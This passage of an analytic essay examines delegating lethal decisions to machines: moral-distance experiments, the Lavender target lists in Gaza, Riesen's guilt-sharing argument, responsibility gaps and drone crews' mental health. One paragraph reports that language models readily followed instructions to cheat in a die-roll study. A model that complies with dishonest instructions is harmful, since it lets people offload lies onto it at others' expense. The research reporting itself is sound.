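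The cadets did this with a basic aid for judging distances, either alone, with a gauge of the risk to allies, or with a yes or no recommendation. After each set of rounds, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the basic aid alone, 72 with the gauge and 59 with the recommendation.

As in the experiments on automation bias, the machine never attacked on its own. The cadets made every decision in all three conditions, yet felt less responsible when the machine helped. A human in the loop can therefore gain moral distance without giving up formal authority. But Salatino and colleagues had expected the cadets to attack more often with more help, and found no significant change. In the hard cases, the cadets attacked about 54% of the time overall. Their estimates of the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone did not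 change either. Feeling less responsible did not make these cadets more willing to fire, at least when the people at risk were imaginary comrades. They might have been less careful with strangers.

A larger set of experiments did find a change in behaviour. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten die rolls that nobody else could see, for one cent per dot, so that anyone could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The 597 participants in the main experiment were honest at very different rates:

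| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | about 95% |
| A machine followed explicit rules that the participant wrote | about 75% |
| A machine learned from example data that the participant picked | about 50% |
| A machine pursued a goal that the participant set on a dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 participants, the results were almost the same among people who chose to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier, because people can get the profit without telling the machine, or themselves, to lie. The researchers were surprised that a quarter of participants wrote dishonest rules, since doing so meant spelling out the lie.

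A commander who loads an exact target profile into a weapon would be doing the military equivalent of writing rules, while one who tells it to keep a road clear and sets an acceptable level of civilian harm is closer to turning the dial. The analogy is weak in one respect, since cheating for a few cents is always dishonest, but killing enemy soldiers may be lawful and is often what the commander openly intends. The experiment therefore gives some reason to worry that commanders will accept harm to civilians that they would not explicitly order, but it doesn't predict that they will kill more enemies through machines.

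In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They asked the machines to cheat no more often than they asked the humans. But when told to cheat fully, about half the human agents refused, even though complying earned them money, while language models from 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly complied. Strongly worded prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Similarly, replacing a human operator with an autonomous weapon may remove someone who could have refused to fire.

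In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and another person, and those who involved an AI gave away significantly less. Participants who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, presumably because they had more guilt to avoid. Dividing money is very different from killing in war, but if soldiers behave similarly, those who find killing hardest would have the strongest reason to leave it to a machine. They may also be the ones most likely to stop a wrongful attack.

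### The Lavender target lists in Gaza

The most important case from an actual war is Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed how it worked in *‘Lavender’* (2024), citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. An officer had to authorise a marked person as a target before aircraft bombed them, often at home, so there was a human in the loop.

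In the first weeks of the war, the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The army let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

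The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the software's reported error rate as 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target was male would have caught hardly any of these mistakes, since a man listed wrongly because of his name or his friends would still pass. The officers' failure to catch them was partly automation bias, but the army had also told them they did not need to check.

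All three components of moral distance were large. The officers worked from data about a person and, on this account, didn't watch that person for days. A drone pilot with the same formal power to approve or refuse a strike would usually have seen far more of the victim. Somebody else dropped the bomb. Although the officers formally made the decision, they treated the software's output "as if it were a human decision", in the investigation's words.

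Abraham's sources also gave their accounts to the Guardian. One officer told the newspaper that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine did the work coldly, which made it easier. This is rare direct testimony that a machine made it easier to choose whom to kill. The officer may have been displacing responsibility onto the software in Bandura's sense. But the officer also trusted a statistical process more than a grieving soldier, and there is some reason to hope that software with no desire for revenge will choose more fairly. That hope needs evidence, which the officers had no chance to collect in twenty seconds per target.

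The army rejects this account. It says the computer's data is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The army also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN reporting. In both accounts people gave the approval, but the accounts differ on how carefully those people checked. Logs showing how long each officer took and how often officers refused would settle much of the disagreement.

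The testimony cannot show that Lavender caused officers to approve more killings than they otherwise would have. The army was fighting after a massacre, wanted many targets quickly, and had adopted a permissive policy on civilian casualties. Any of these could have had the same effect even if people had compiled the target lists by hand. The case does show that a human in the loop can be very far from the victim and from the decision, further than a supervisor on the loop who watches one drone on clear video and has time to stop it.

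## The argument that delegation lightens soldiers' guilt

Moral distance can make people feel less guilty without making them any less to blame. Philosophers who defend autonomous weapons for soldiers' sake argue that soldiers who hand killing over to a machine are also less to blame, and that a state has a duty to give them this relief. The argument grew out of an earlier one about drones.

### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

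The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted aircraft in *Moral Predators* (2010) with the principle of unnecessary risk. It holds that someone who orders another person to do something good should not, other things being equal, expose that person to lethal risk that doesn't help achieve the goal. If a robot can defuse a roadside bomb as well as a soldier can, a commander should send the robot. Strawser concluded that a military is obliged to use drones instead of crewed aircraft for a just action if it can do so without a significant loss of capability. He saw drones as continuing a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014).

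Strawser foresaw that someone might use the principle to defend autonomous weapons, and rejected that use. Strong enough reasons can override the principle, and Strawser thought the principled objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough. The principle also gives little support for replacing remote pilots, because a pilot in Nevada is already about as safe from the enemy as a soldier can be. Taking that pilot out of the loop saves hardly any lives on the pilot's own side.

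### Riesen's extension

Riesen thinks that Strawser reached this result by counting only lethal risk. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for the Blog of the APA, Riesen points out that soldiers also suffer depression, anxiety, PTSD and guilt. Riesen therefore extends the principle of unnecessary risk, so that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary moral, psychological or lethal risk. Moral risk is the risk of becoming culpable, which Riesen regards as bad for the soldier who becomes so.

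Riesen sees the drone operators' burden as a reason to automate further, but Christian Enemark's *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* had earlier argued that if operators really risk moral injury, this undermines the case for sending drones instead of troops to dangerous places, and may be a reason to restrain drone strikes.

One can write Riesen's argument as six premises and a conclusion:

1. A state should not expose its soldiers to lethal, psychological or moral risk that it could avoid without making its forces less effective.
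2. Soldiers who decide on individual killings, on the battlefield or at a drone's controls, risk both psychological harm and blame.
3. Autonomous weapons reduce the psychological harm, because fewer people have to make life-and-death decisions.
4. Autonomous weapons reduce soldiers' blame, because responsibility for mistakes moves to senior commanders, companies, governments and regulators, and more people share it.
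5. No other feasible measure reduces these risks as far.
6. The weapons obey the laws of war as reliably, on average, as weapons with a human in the loop.

Therefore, a state fighting a just war has a strong reason to develop and use such weapons. Riesen's *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls this obligation "prima facie", meaning that weightier reasons could override it. One possible reason is the worry that wars become easier to start when soldiers suffer less in them.

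Riesen's condition about the laws of war is fairly modest. Some defenders of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, expect machines to fight more justly than people, but Riesen requires them only to match the average human-controlled weapon. If they do no better than that, civilians are no safer than before, and the whole benefit goes to the soldiers. Weapons with the same average can also make different kinds of errors. Two weapons might each make ten unlawful attacks in a thousand, with one weapon's errors scattered at random and all of the other's falling on people trying to surrender.

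The argument covers weapons with a human out of the loop as well as on it, and it is hard to see why it would justify only supervised weapons. If a weapon meets the legal standard by itself, the state has no clear reason to expose a supervisor to distress and blame. If it meets the standard only because a supervisor catches its mistakes, that person still has to judge who may be killed and can still be to blame for judging badly. A defender of supervised weapons could answer that a rarely needed supervisor is a sensible precaution and carries a lighter burden than someone who approves every attack. This is plausible, but it means that supervision reduces the burden on soldiers without removing it.

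Strawser and two colleagues objected in 2015 that autonomous weapons will never have moral judgment, which ethical decisions require. Riesen replies that these weapons are not moral agents and don't need judgment of their own. They extend the agency of the people who use them, and it is for engineers to test whether they can reliably carry out judgments that people made beforehand. This resembles Wood's account of will-extending weapons and has the same awkward consequence that people still do the killing. Riesen can accept that, because the argument only requires that most of those people no longer be young soldiers. Delegation would then move guilt to other people without removing it.

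### Moral injury as damage to character

A related argument comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar describe moral injury as a deterioration of character. On this view, a veteran who comes home unable to trust or care about anyone is in pain and has also become a worse person through military service. They argue that just societies are committed to preventing this, so if autonomous weapons would free soldiers from "the onus of killing", armed forces might be obliged to use them. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander reads the paper as concluding that deployment is therefore ethically imperative.

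That reading may be too strong. Cappuccio and colleagues also consider moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice, and find "problematic trade-offs" between the two dangers. Gökhan Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, thinks deskilling is a serious threat because soldiers learn military virtues by practicing them repeatedly on the job. Soldiers learn to recognize doubtful cases by deciding many times whether to hold fire. A supervisor who has only watched a machine decide may not have learned this, yet an army would rely on that person to step in when the machine meets one.

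Cappuccio and colleagues also ask whether autonomous weapons prevent moral injury better than similar measures would. Riesen's argument requires that they do, but Riesen mostly asserts this. Shorter shifts, better intelligence or stricter rules about when to fire might all spare soldiers some guilt while leaving a person to approve each attack.

### One commander or a panel of eleven

Riesen supports the premise about blame with a thought experiment. During a just war, the United States is considering a drone strike on a house containing three high-level terrorists and three civilians. The strike would not endanger American troops, a ground attack is impossible, and American forces will lose the terrorists once they leave, although nothing suggests they are an active threat. Either one senior commander decides, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four senior commanders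 hears the case and holds a secret vote.

Suppose the commander and the panel are equally likely to judge correctly, and both would order the strike. Suppose also that both would be wrong, because killing the terrorists was not worth the civilians' lives. Whoever decides is then culpable. Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the culpability and the guilt and distress that follow.

An obvious objection is that the total amount of blame is the same either way. Riesen replies that blame is like pain, which becomes disproportionately worse as it grows more intense. It is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred units. Riesen thinks blame also becomes disproportionately worse as one person bears more of it, but only proportionally worse as more people bear it.

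Riesen gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this could work. Suppose the commander bears 100 units of blame, and that *c* units have a badness of *c* to the power 1.5 for the person who bears them. Doubling someone's blame then makes it about 2.8 times as bad.

| Who bears the blame | Units per person | Total badness |
|---|---|---|
| The commander alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Eleven people, dividing it equally | 9.1 | about 302 |
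| Eleven people, with about a fifth of the commander's blame each | 20.2 | 1,000 |
| Eleven people, each bearing it whole | 100 | 11,000 |

The outcome is less than a third as bad as with a lone commander if the panel divides the blame, but eleven times worse if each member bears all of it. For the panel to be the better choice, Riesen needs each member to bear less than about 20 units, which is far less than the commander would bear, but the division doesn't have to be exact.

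It is doubtful that sharing a decision divides the guilt for it. If five robbers beat a guard to death together, a court may convict each of them of murder. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to credit each member of a group with only an equal share of what they do together. But being one of eleven voters does seem less serious than ordering a strike alone, particularly for a member who argued against it and lost. Each voter's guilt may lie somewhere between an equal share and the full amount, but Riesen's case doesn't show where.

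The exponent is also a guess. Culpability is not a feeling, so it may not worsen in the same way as pain, which hurts more as it intensifies, or guilty feelings, which may do the same. The largest step could equally be from innocence to having wrongly killed anyone, with further blame adding less and less. With an exponent of 0.5, the lone commander's blame has a badness of 10 and the panel's about 33, even if its members divide the blame equally.

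Applying the case to autonomous weapons raises another problem, because one software fault can cause many deaths. Suppose that twenty soldiers would each have wrongly killed one person and borne 100 units of blame. At an exponent of 1.5, the total badness is 20,000. If a single fault causes all twenty deaths instead, and eleven engineers divide the 2,000 units of blame equally, the total rises to almost 27,000. Under Riesen's own assumption, it would then be better to leave the decisions with the soldiers, because automation has concentrated the blame on fewer people.

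The panel also keeps humans in the loop, since its eleven members must vote before anyone fires. If spreading blame is valuable, armed forces could do some of it by having several people approve each strike. This would be impossible against a missile forty seconds away, but it could be done before a strike on a house that somebody has been watching for days.

### The responsibility gap

Whether soldiers bear less blame depends on who is culpable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Some philosophers think nobody is. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines whose behavior no person can fully predict because they learn from their surroundings.

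Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. Sparrow argued that the designers are not responsible, because they built a machine that would adapt in ways they could not predict. The commander is not responsible either, because he had no control over how the machine chose its targets. No one can hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment. The laws of war require that someone answer for a killing, so Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

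If Sparrow is right, on-the-loop soldiers may well be less to blame than soldiers who approve each attack. But Sparrow considered the designer, the commander and the machine, not a supervisor. A supervisor who could see the white flags and had thirty seconds to stop the aircraft can surely answer for letting it attack, but one who had only two seconds probably can't. The gap therefore relieves supervisors of blame only to the extent that they lack real control, and nobody else takes on that blame. This is a poor defense of the weapons, because Sparrow counts the missing blame as a reason to forbid them. Riesen denies that any gap exists.

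Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also reject Sparrow's gap, using his own comparison with child soldiers. A child soldier may understand too little to be fully responsible for a killing, but this doesn't excuse the adults who supplied the gun. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for what those children did. It is likewise negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and let them drive alone. Miller agrees that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm it does. On this view, those who chose the weapon are more to blame if it is unpredictable, and a private who only has to watch it may be largely blameless.

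Courts may be unable to establish blame even when someone is morally responsible. Güneysu calls impunity "the most probable outcome" of giving weapons more autonomy, because criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and nobody may have had one when a weapon malfunctions unforeseeably. Even when a person knowingly deploys a defective weapon, the weapon's opacity makes that knowledge hard to prove. But a commander who escapes conviction for lack of evidence is as culpable as one who is convicted, so impunity lowers the risk of punishment without reducing the moral risk Riesen describes.

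### Tolerance levels

Riesen relies on Simpson and Müller for the claim that blame moves to other people. They borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be given its benefits, its cost, the harm when it fails and who suffers that harm. Their example is a bridge that collapses. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If the builder followed the official standard in good faith but the standard was too lax, the public authorities are responsible. If the bridge falls in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to build for such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

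Regulators would set the standard for an autonomous weapon and license it, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in the conditions it was approved for. In the earlier example of drones hunting tanks on a valley road, suppose a drone kills the driver of an excavator. The manufacturer is to blame if it hid that the software confuses excavators with tanks, and the commander is to blame for sending the drones to a place with roadworks if the licence covered only empty farmland. Riesen accepts that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon in a situation it wasn't designed for is culpable.

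Simpson and Müller's account still leaves some deaths for which nobody is to blame. If the best achievable weapon attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants, using it could be permissible, and nobody would deserve blame for that civilian's death. The death would still be a tragedy and infringe the victim's rights. Riesen cites their paper while saying that there is no gap in responsibility. That is true of the gap Sparrow describes, but it overlooks deaths like this one.

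They attach two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Both are stricter than Riesen's requirement that the weapon match human-controlled ones. The second could rule out moving a soldier from approving attacks to supervising the weapon, since a state that could protect more civilians by having a person approve each attack would have to do so, regardless of the burden on the soldier.

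Under this scheme, an on-the-loop soldier may be less to blame if the weapon is reliable enough on its own. But a regulator might license less reliable software because a person is watching it. Suppose the limit is one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants, the software alone would attack two, and the supervisor is supposed to prevent one of those two attacks. The supervisor is then part of the safety system and is open to blame for any lapse that an attentive person would have avoided.

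How much blame delegation can spare soldiers also depends on how much they would otherwise bear. A drone operator who makes every reasonable check and still kills a civilian isn't culpable. Simpson and Müller also allow, as a controversial possibility, that soldiers low in the chain of command are sometimes justified in following unjust orders. Handing such decisions to a machine would not reduce these soldiers' blame, because they had none. The clearest gain is in cases where a soldier would have acted culpably. Riesen mentions killing a civilian "for my own fear-based reasons", which is a much greater danger for infantry in a doorway than for a drone operator in Nevada. So replacing frightened soldiers with machines might prevent a good deal of culpability, but moving a drone operator from approval to supervision might prevent little.

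### Joint responsibility

Miller offers a different way to fill the gap, based on joint actions such as the drone crew's killing of the man burying a bomb. Each person is responsible for their own part and also, jointly with the others, for the result. Responsibility can earn praise as well as blame, and Miller presumes that this crew deserves some praise for saving innocent lives.

The people who set a supervised weapon's limits and deploy it are jointly responsible for what it does, and in principle the operator who can override it shares that responsibility. Operators cannot shift all of their responsibility to the commander, because Miller expects them to refuse an unlawful attack even under orders. Their share depends on which of Miller's three kinds of supervision applies. A soldier on the loop has about the same responsibility as one in the loop if there is time to judge each attack,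 and less if there isn't.

Joint responsibility is a problem for the panel's arithmetic because Miller holds each person responsible for the whole result. But Miller also allows that an operator's moral responsibility may be diminished, and that punishment could depend partly on how much each person contributed, with commanders generally facing more. That would put the total between 302 and 11,000.

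Even if letting someone die is usually less bad than killing them, a supervisor whose job is to stop the machine has a much weaker excuse for letting it kill than a stranger who happens to be near the stop button. Few people would excuse a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown on the grounds that the lifeguard did nothing. If the supervisor also launched the weapon, it is odd to say they merely let it kill, just as someone who sets a dog on a burglar and doesn't call it off when it turns on a child has done more than stand by.

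Physical safety could even make supervisors more culpable than soldiers at the front. Andrew Rebera and Nathan Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, say that soldiers who face no danger should get complex decisions right more often, and are plausibly culpable for errors and oversights that might be excusable on a battlefield. An infantryman who shoots a civilian while under fire can plead fear and confusion, whereas a supervisor who is out of danger would need a different excuse, such as having had only three seconds to decide. But drone operators who approve attacks are already just as safe, so this argument applies more to soldiers who leave the battlefield than to those who move from approving attacks to supervising them.

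### The moral crumple zone

All these accounts concern the blame people deserve, which may be quite different from the blame they receive. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

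Longo argues that this happens when an organisation appoints a supervisor in name only. Real oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Without these, the operator is mainly a convenient person to blame. Engineers can deflect blame by saying that the system met its requirements, and managers by saying that they followed expert advice.

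A civilian accident shows how this can happen to someone on the loop. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named this inattention as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Although several parties had contributed to the death, prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the person nearest the machine. Vasquez was at fault, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

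The military record is less clear. The investigator of the *Vincennes* shootdown recommended no disciplinary action, and the inquiry into the loss of the Tornado did not attribute it to the Patriot crew alone. Armed forces have reasons to protect their own people, and may prefer to describe a death as an accident that was nobody's fault. But they could be tempted to blame a young sergeant in other circumstances, such as a public scandal over a weapon that a government has spent billions on.

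In a moral crumple zone, the on-the-loop soldier receives more blame than before without deserving more. Riesen wants blame to move up the chain of command and out to companies, "exactly where it ought to be", and admits that this will require new procedures for tracking responsibility. Miller would write responsibilities into each person's role beforehand, so that nobody could later disown them. Until an armed force takes such steps, the soldier at the screen remains the easiest person to blame.

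### Guilt without blame

Even a fair system of blame might not determine how guilty soldiers feel. Güneysu, drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on massacres, expects operators to start treating a successful weapon as an authority whose choices they need not question. Shifting responsibility to the weapon would make them feel less guilty, but they would not deserve less blame, and they might deserve more because they stopped questioning its choices.

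Alexander worries that delegation may leave soldiers with a moral burden even when they are not at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but we expect him to feel something that a bystander would not, and would think it strange if he shrugged and drove on. This is an example of moral luck, in which our moral view of people depends partly on things they could not control. Alexander suggests that the operator of an autonomous weapon may be in the driver's position after it kills unlawfully, and that the owner of a self-driving car would probably feel the same after it struck a pedestrian.

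A commander can train Marines thoroughly and still not control what each of them does on patrol. If one murders a civilian, the commander may feel responsible for having sent that Marine out, and in some cases is also legally accountable. A supervisor who launches an autonomous weapon that later kills a family could feel similarly responsible, even after an inquiry has traced the fault to a company on another continent.

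## Whether delegation protects soldiers' mental health

A supervisor who feels guilty after an inquiry has cleared them is suffering, whether or not the guilt makes sense. If this happens often, supervision will not protect soldiers' mental health, no matter how blame is divided. Riesen's argument, by contrast, depends on people suffering less psychological harm when a machine makes the individual decisions to attack.

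No published study seems to have measured the mental health of people who supervise lethal autonomous weapons. Alexander writes that the only data on moral distress from such new technology come from the crews of remotely piloted aircraft. The anthropologist Tine Molendijk and two colleagues noted the same lack of direct evidence in an abstract in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference Materials*. Sailors have supervised automatic guns for decades, but those guns mostly defend against missiles rather than people, so studying their crews could reveal little about the effects of supervising attacks on people.

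Drone crews are the nearest substitute for soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons. Drone crews fire the weapons themselves, so their experience can't show how supervision affects people. It can suggest which parts of remote killing do harm, and so which of them supervision might remove.

### PTSD among drone crews

The best-known comparison is *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013), by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber. They used the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots and of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan, and counted twelve kinds of diagnosis and counselling between October 2003 and December 2011. The drone pilots had 25.0 new cases per 1,000 person-years and the other pilots had 15.9, but the groups differed in age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems.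 After Otto and Webber adjusted for these differences, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other pilots (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), which is compatible with no difference.

Taking pilots out of the aircraft therefore did not measurably improve their mental health. But pilots over Iraq and Afghanistan faced much less enemy fire than soldiers on the ground, so there was less danger for drones to remove.

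The psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues used questionnaires instead of records. Of the 1,084 US Air Force drone operators they surveyed, 4.3% reported moderate to extreme symptoms in a pattern that fits PTSD, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014). Live Science's *Drone Pilots Suffer PTSD Just Like Those in Combat* compares this with a rate of 8.7% in the general population. That comparison makes the job look safer than it is, because 8.7% is an estimate of how many Americans will have PTSD at some point in their lives, while psychiatrists estimate that about 3.5% have it in any one year. The headline is also easy to misread. Chappelle told Live Science that operators had much the same symptoms as other military personnel with PTSD, not that they had PTSD as often.

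*Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) followed the medical and administrative records of enlisted soldiers. After adjustment, drone operators' risk of receiving a PTSD diagnosis was 34% lower than other soldiers'. But they were 35% less likely to be screened for PTSD, and the operators who filled in the screening questionnaire scored about the same as other soldiers. Less screening may therefore explain some of the difference in diagnoses, although doctors may have screened fewer operators because fewer had symptoms. Many Army operators also flew unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, so they would have killed less often than the crew of an armed Reaper.

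*The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 41 Israeli air force drone operators during 2014, a year that included a seven-week war in Gaza. It found no sign of clinical PTSD, but questionnaire scores indicated mild depression in 22% of the operators and anxiety in 27%. Operators with more than three years in the job scored about twice as high for depression as newer ones (5.7 against 2.6 out of 63), while those with combat experience did not differ significantly from those without it. The sample was small, and at most 34 people completed each trauma questionnaire. Participation was voluntary, and some operators may have feared that colleagues in their small community would recognise their answers.

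### Why the rates conflict

The rates vary even within the US Air Force:

| Group and method | Share with PTSD or its symptoms |
|---|---|
| Drone operators, medical records | about 1% |
| Drone operators, a survey that about half of them answered | 1.57% with high levels of symptoms |
| Drone operators, Chappelle's survey of 1,084 | 4.3% |
| For comparison, US troops returning from deployment | 10% to 18% |

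Medical records include only people who saw a doctor and received a diagnosis. Pilots may not report flashbacks because they could lose permission to fly. Questionnaires identify some of the people whom medical records miss, but they also count people whom a clinician would not diagnose after an interview. Gal and colleagues describe an American study that used clinical interviews and found no current case of PTSD due to remote warfare, although many operators were distressed. The most distressed operators did not name remote warfare as an important cause.

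The comparison group matters just as much. Drone operators look fairly healthy compared with infantry returning from Afghanistan, but not compared with other pilots, whom air forces select for good health. Studies also measure different outcomes. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) cites a 2023 literature review which found that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than those who work with crewed aircraft. "Psychiatric symptoms" is a much wider category than PTSD. Surveys cited by Gal and colleagues found high levels of exhaustion and burnout in 14% to 26% of one group of American operators, several times the share with PTSD in any of the Air Force figures.

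Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*. They think doctors may underdiagnose PTSD in operators because someone who kills by remote control faces no threat to their own life, so the experience often fails to meet the official definition of a traumatic event. This is doubtful for recent cases, since the current diagnostic manual accepts events that people see on a screen as part of their work. Xue and colleagues also write that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, but their figures for Army operators are lower than those for deployed troops.

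Public impressions of drone crews' suffering rest on even less evidence. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* notes that almost two decades after the first armed Predator mission, only a handful of airmen had told their stories. Some of those stories are harrowing, but airmen who speak to film-makers are unlikely to be typical of drone crews.

All these studies could also miss people who left the service because of what they had seen, and distress that appears years later. Most of them did not measure moral injury, which is closer to the harm that delegation is supposed to prevent. The evidence suggests that a minority of drone operators develop serious symptoms despite their physical safety, though the proportion is probably smaller than among troops in ground combat.

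### Killing, watching and shift work

The causes are hard to separate because the same person may watch a man for weeks, help kill him, and then drive home at dawn after a twelve-hour shift.

Research on ground troops suggests that killing may be harmful in itself. In 2010 the psychologist Shira Maguen and colleagues published a study of 2,797 American soldiers back from Iraq, 40% of whom said they had killed or been responsible for a killing. These soldiers reported more symptoms of PTSD and more trouble with alcohol, anger and relationships, even after the researchers controlled for other combat exposure. But the study grouped soldiers who pulled a trigger with soldiers who felt responsible for a death in some other way, so it doesn't show whether handing the act to a machine would help.

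Xue and colleagues report that drone crew members who only watch feel less guilt than those who select and strike targets, although rates of diagnosed PTSD may be similar. This comparison is directly relevant to delegation, but the evidence behind it is weak. They cite the study of Army operators for higher burnout and moral distress among strike crews, but that study's stated measures were PTSD screening, symptom scores and diagnoses, which do not include burnout or moral distress.

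More useful data come from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, which Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues presented in August 2026. They surveyed about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft, asking how often each had experienced sixteen kinds of combat event through a screen. They then compared the answers with scores for three forms of moral injury: witnessing wrongs, doing wrong oneself and betrayal by others. Events involving noncombatants and events for which the person felt responsible had especially strong links to moral injury. These links were strongest for moral injury from witnessing wrongs.

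That result suggests that what happens to the victims, and how responsible people feel for it, matters more than being near violence. But the survey took place at one point in time, and distress may lead people to remember more events or feel more responsible for them. The questionnaire also measures moral injury partly by asking whether people have seen things they consider wrong, so some link with seeing civilians harmed is almost inevitable.

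Crews say such events are harder to bear when they have watched the victims for a long time. The psychologist Seth Norrholm, who led the 2023 literature review, told Army Times that crews sometimes track a target for years. Pilots of small drones at the front may see their victims from even closer. Molendijk said in an interview with Radboud University that soldiers in an average firefight in Afghanistan saw only flames in the mountains, while a drone pilot wearing video goggles can follow someone until they are practically side by side, kill them, and see the result.

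Ordinary working conditions may do as much harm as either. In Chappelle's sample, PTSD was more likely among operators who had spent at least 25 months in the job or worked at least 51 hours a week, according to Live Science. Xue and colleagues report that rotating shifts, long hours and long tenure predicted distress better than exposure to combat did. Working conditions and combat exposure overlap, since someone who works longer also sees more strikes. Still, flying crewed aircraft affects sleep too. Kieffer and Stahlman's *Mental Health Disorders, Behavioral Health Problems, Fatigue and Sleep Outcomes*, which covered the US Air Force from 2003 to 2019, found more sleep disorders among drone pilots, their crews and pilots of crewed aircraft than in other Air Force occupations.

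### What would change for a supervisor

Whether supervision helps depends on which of these causes matters most.

| If the harm comes mainly from | Moving from approval to supervision would probably |
|---|---|
| Watching victims closely | Help if software does the watching and the supervisor sees little or no video |
| Deciding that someone should die | Help, unless letting an attack proceed feels like a decision too |
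| Being unable to prevent a wrong | Make things worse when attacks come too fast to judge |
| Long hours and night shifts | Change little unless the force also shortens the hours |
| Danger to one's own life | Change little for crews who are already far from the front |

Delegation might spare supervisors the weeks of watching a target's family life, but thirty seconds of good video is enough to see a child run towards the targeted vehicle. Removing the video would protect supervisors better, though it would also hide the mistakes they are there to catch.

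If deciding to kill does the harm, much depends on how supervisors understand their own role. The psychologist Rachel MacNair uses the term "perpetration-induced traumatic stress" for symptoms that come from having harmed someone rather than from having been in danger. Xue and colleagues regard drone operators as an unusually pure case, because they kill without facing physical threat. A supervisor may escape this kind of stress if they think "the machine killed him" rather than "I let it kill him." Xue and colleagues also cite the psychiatrist Larry Dewey, who has treated many veterans and holds that how a person killed matters less than understanding that they have taken a life. If Dewey is right, an override button gives little protection to supervisors who think about what happened.

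If supervising attacks is worse for soldiers' mental health than approving them, helplessness is the most likely cause. When ten seconds is too short to judge a target, an analyst whose approval is required can refuse, and the people in the vehicle live, but a supervisor has to either watch the attack happen or stop it without knowing whether it was justified.

### Moral enmeshment

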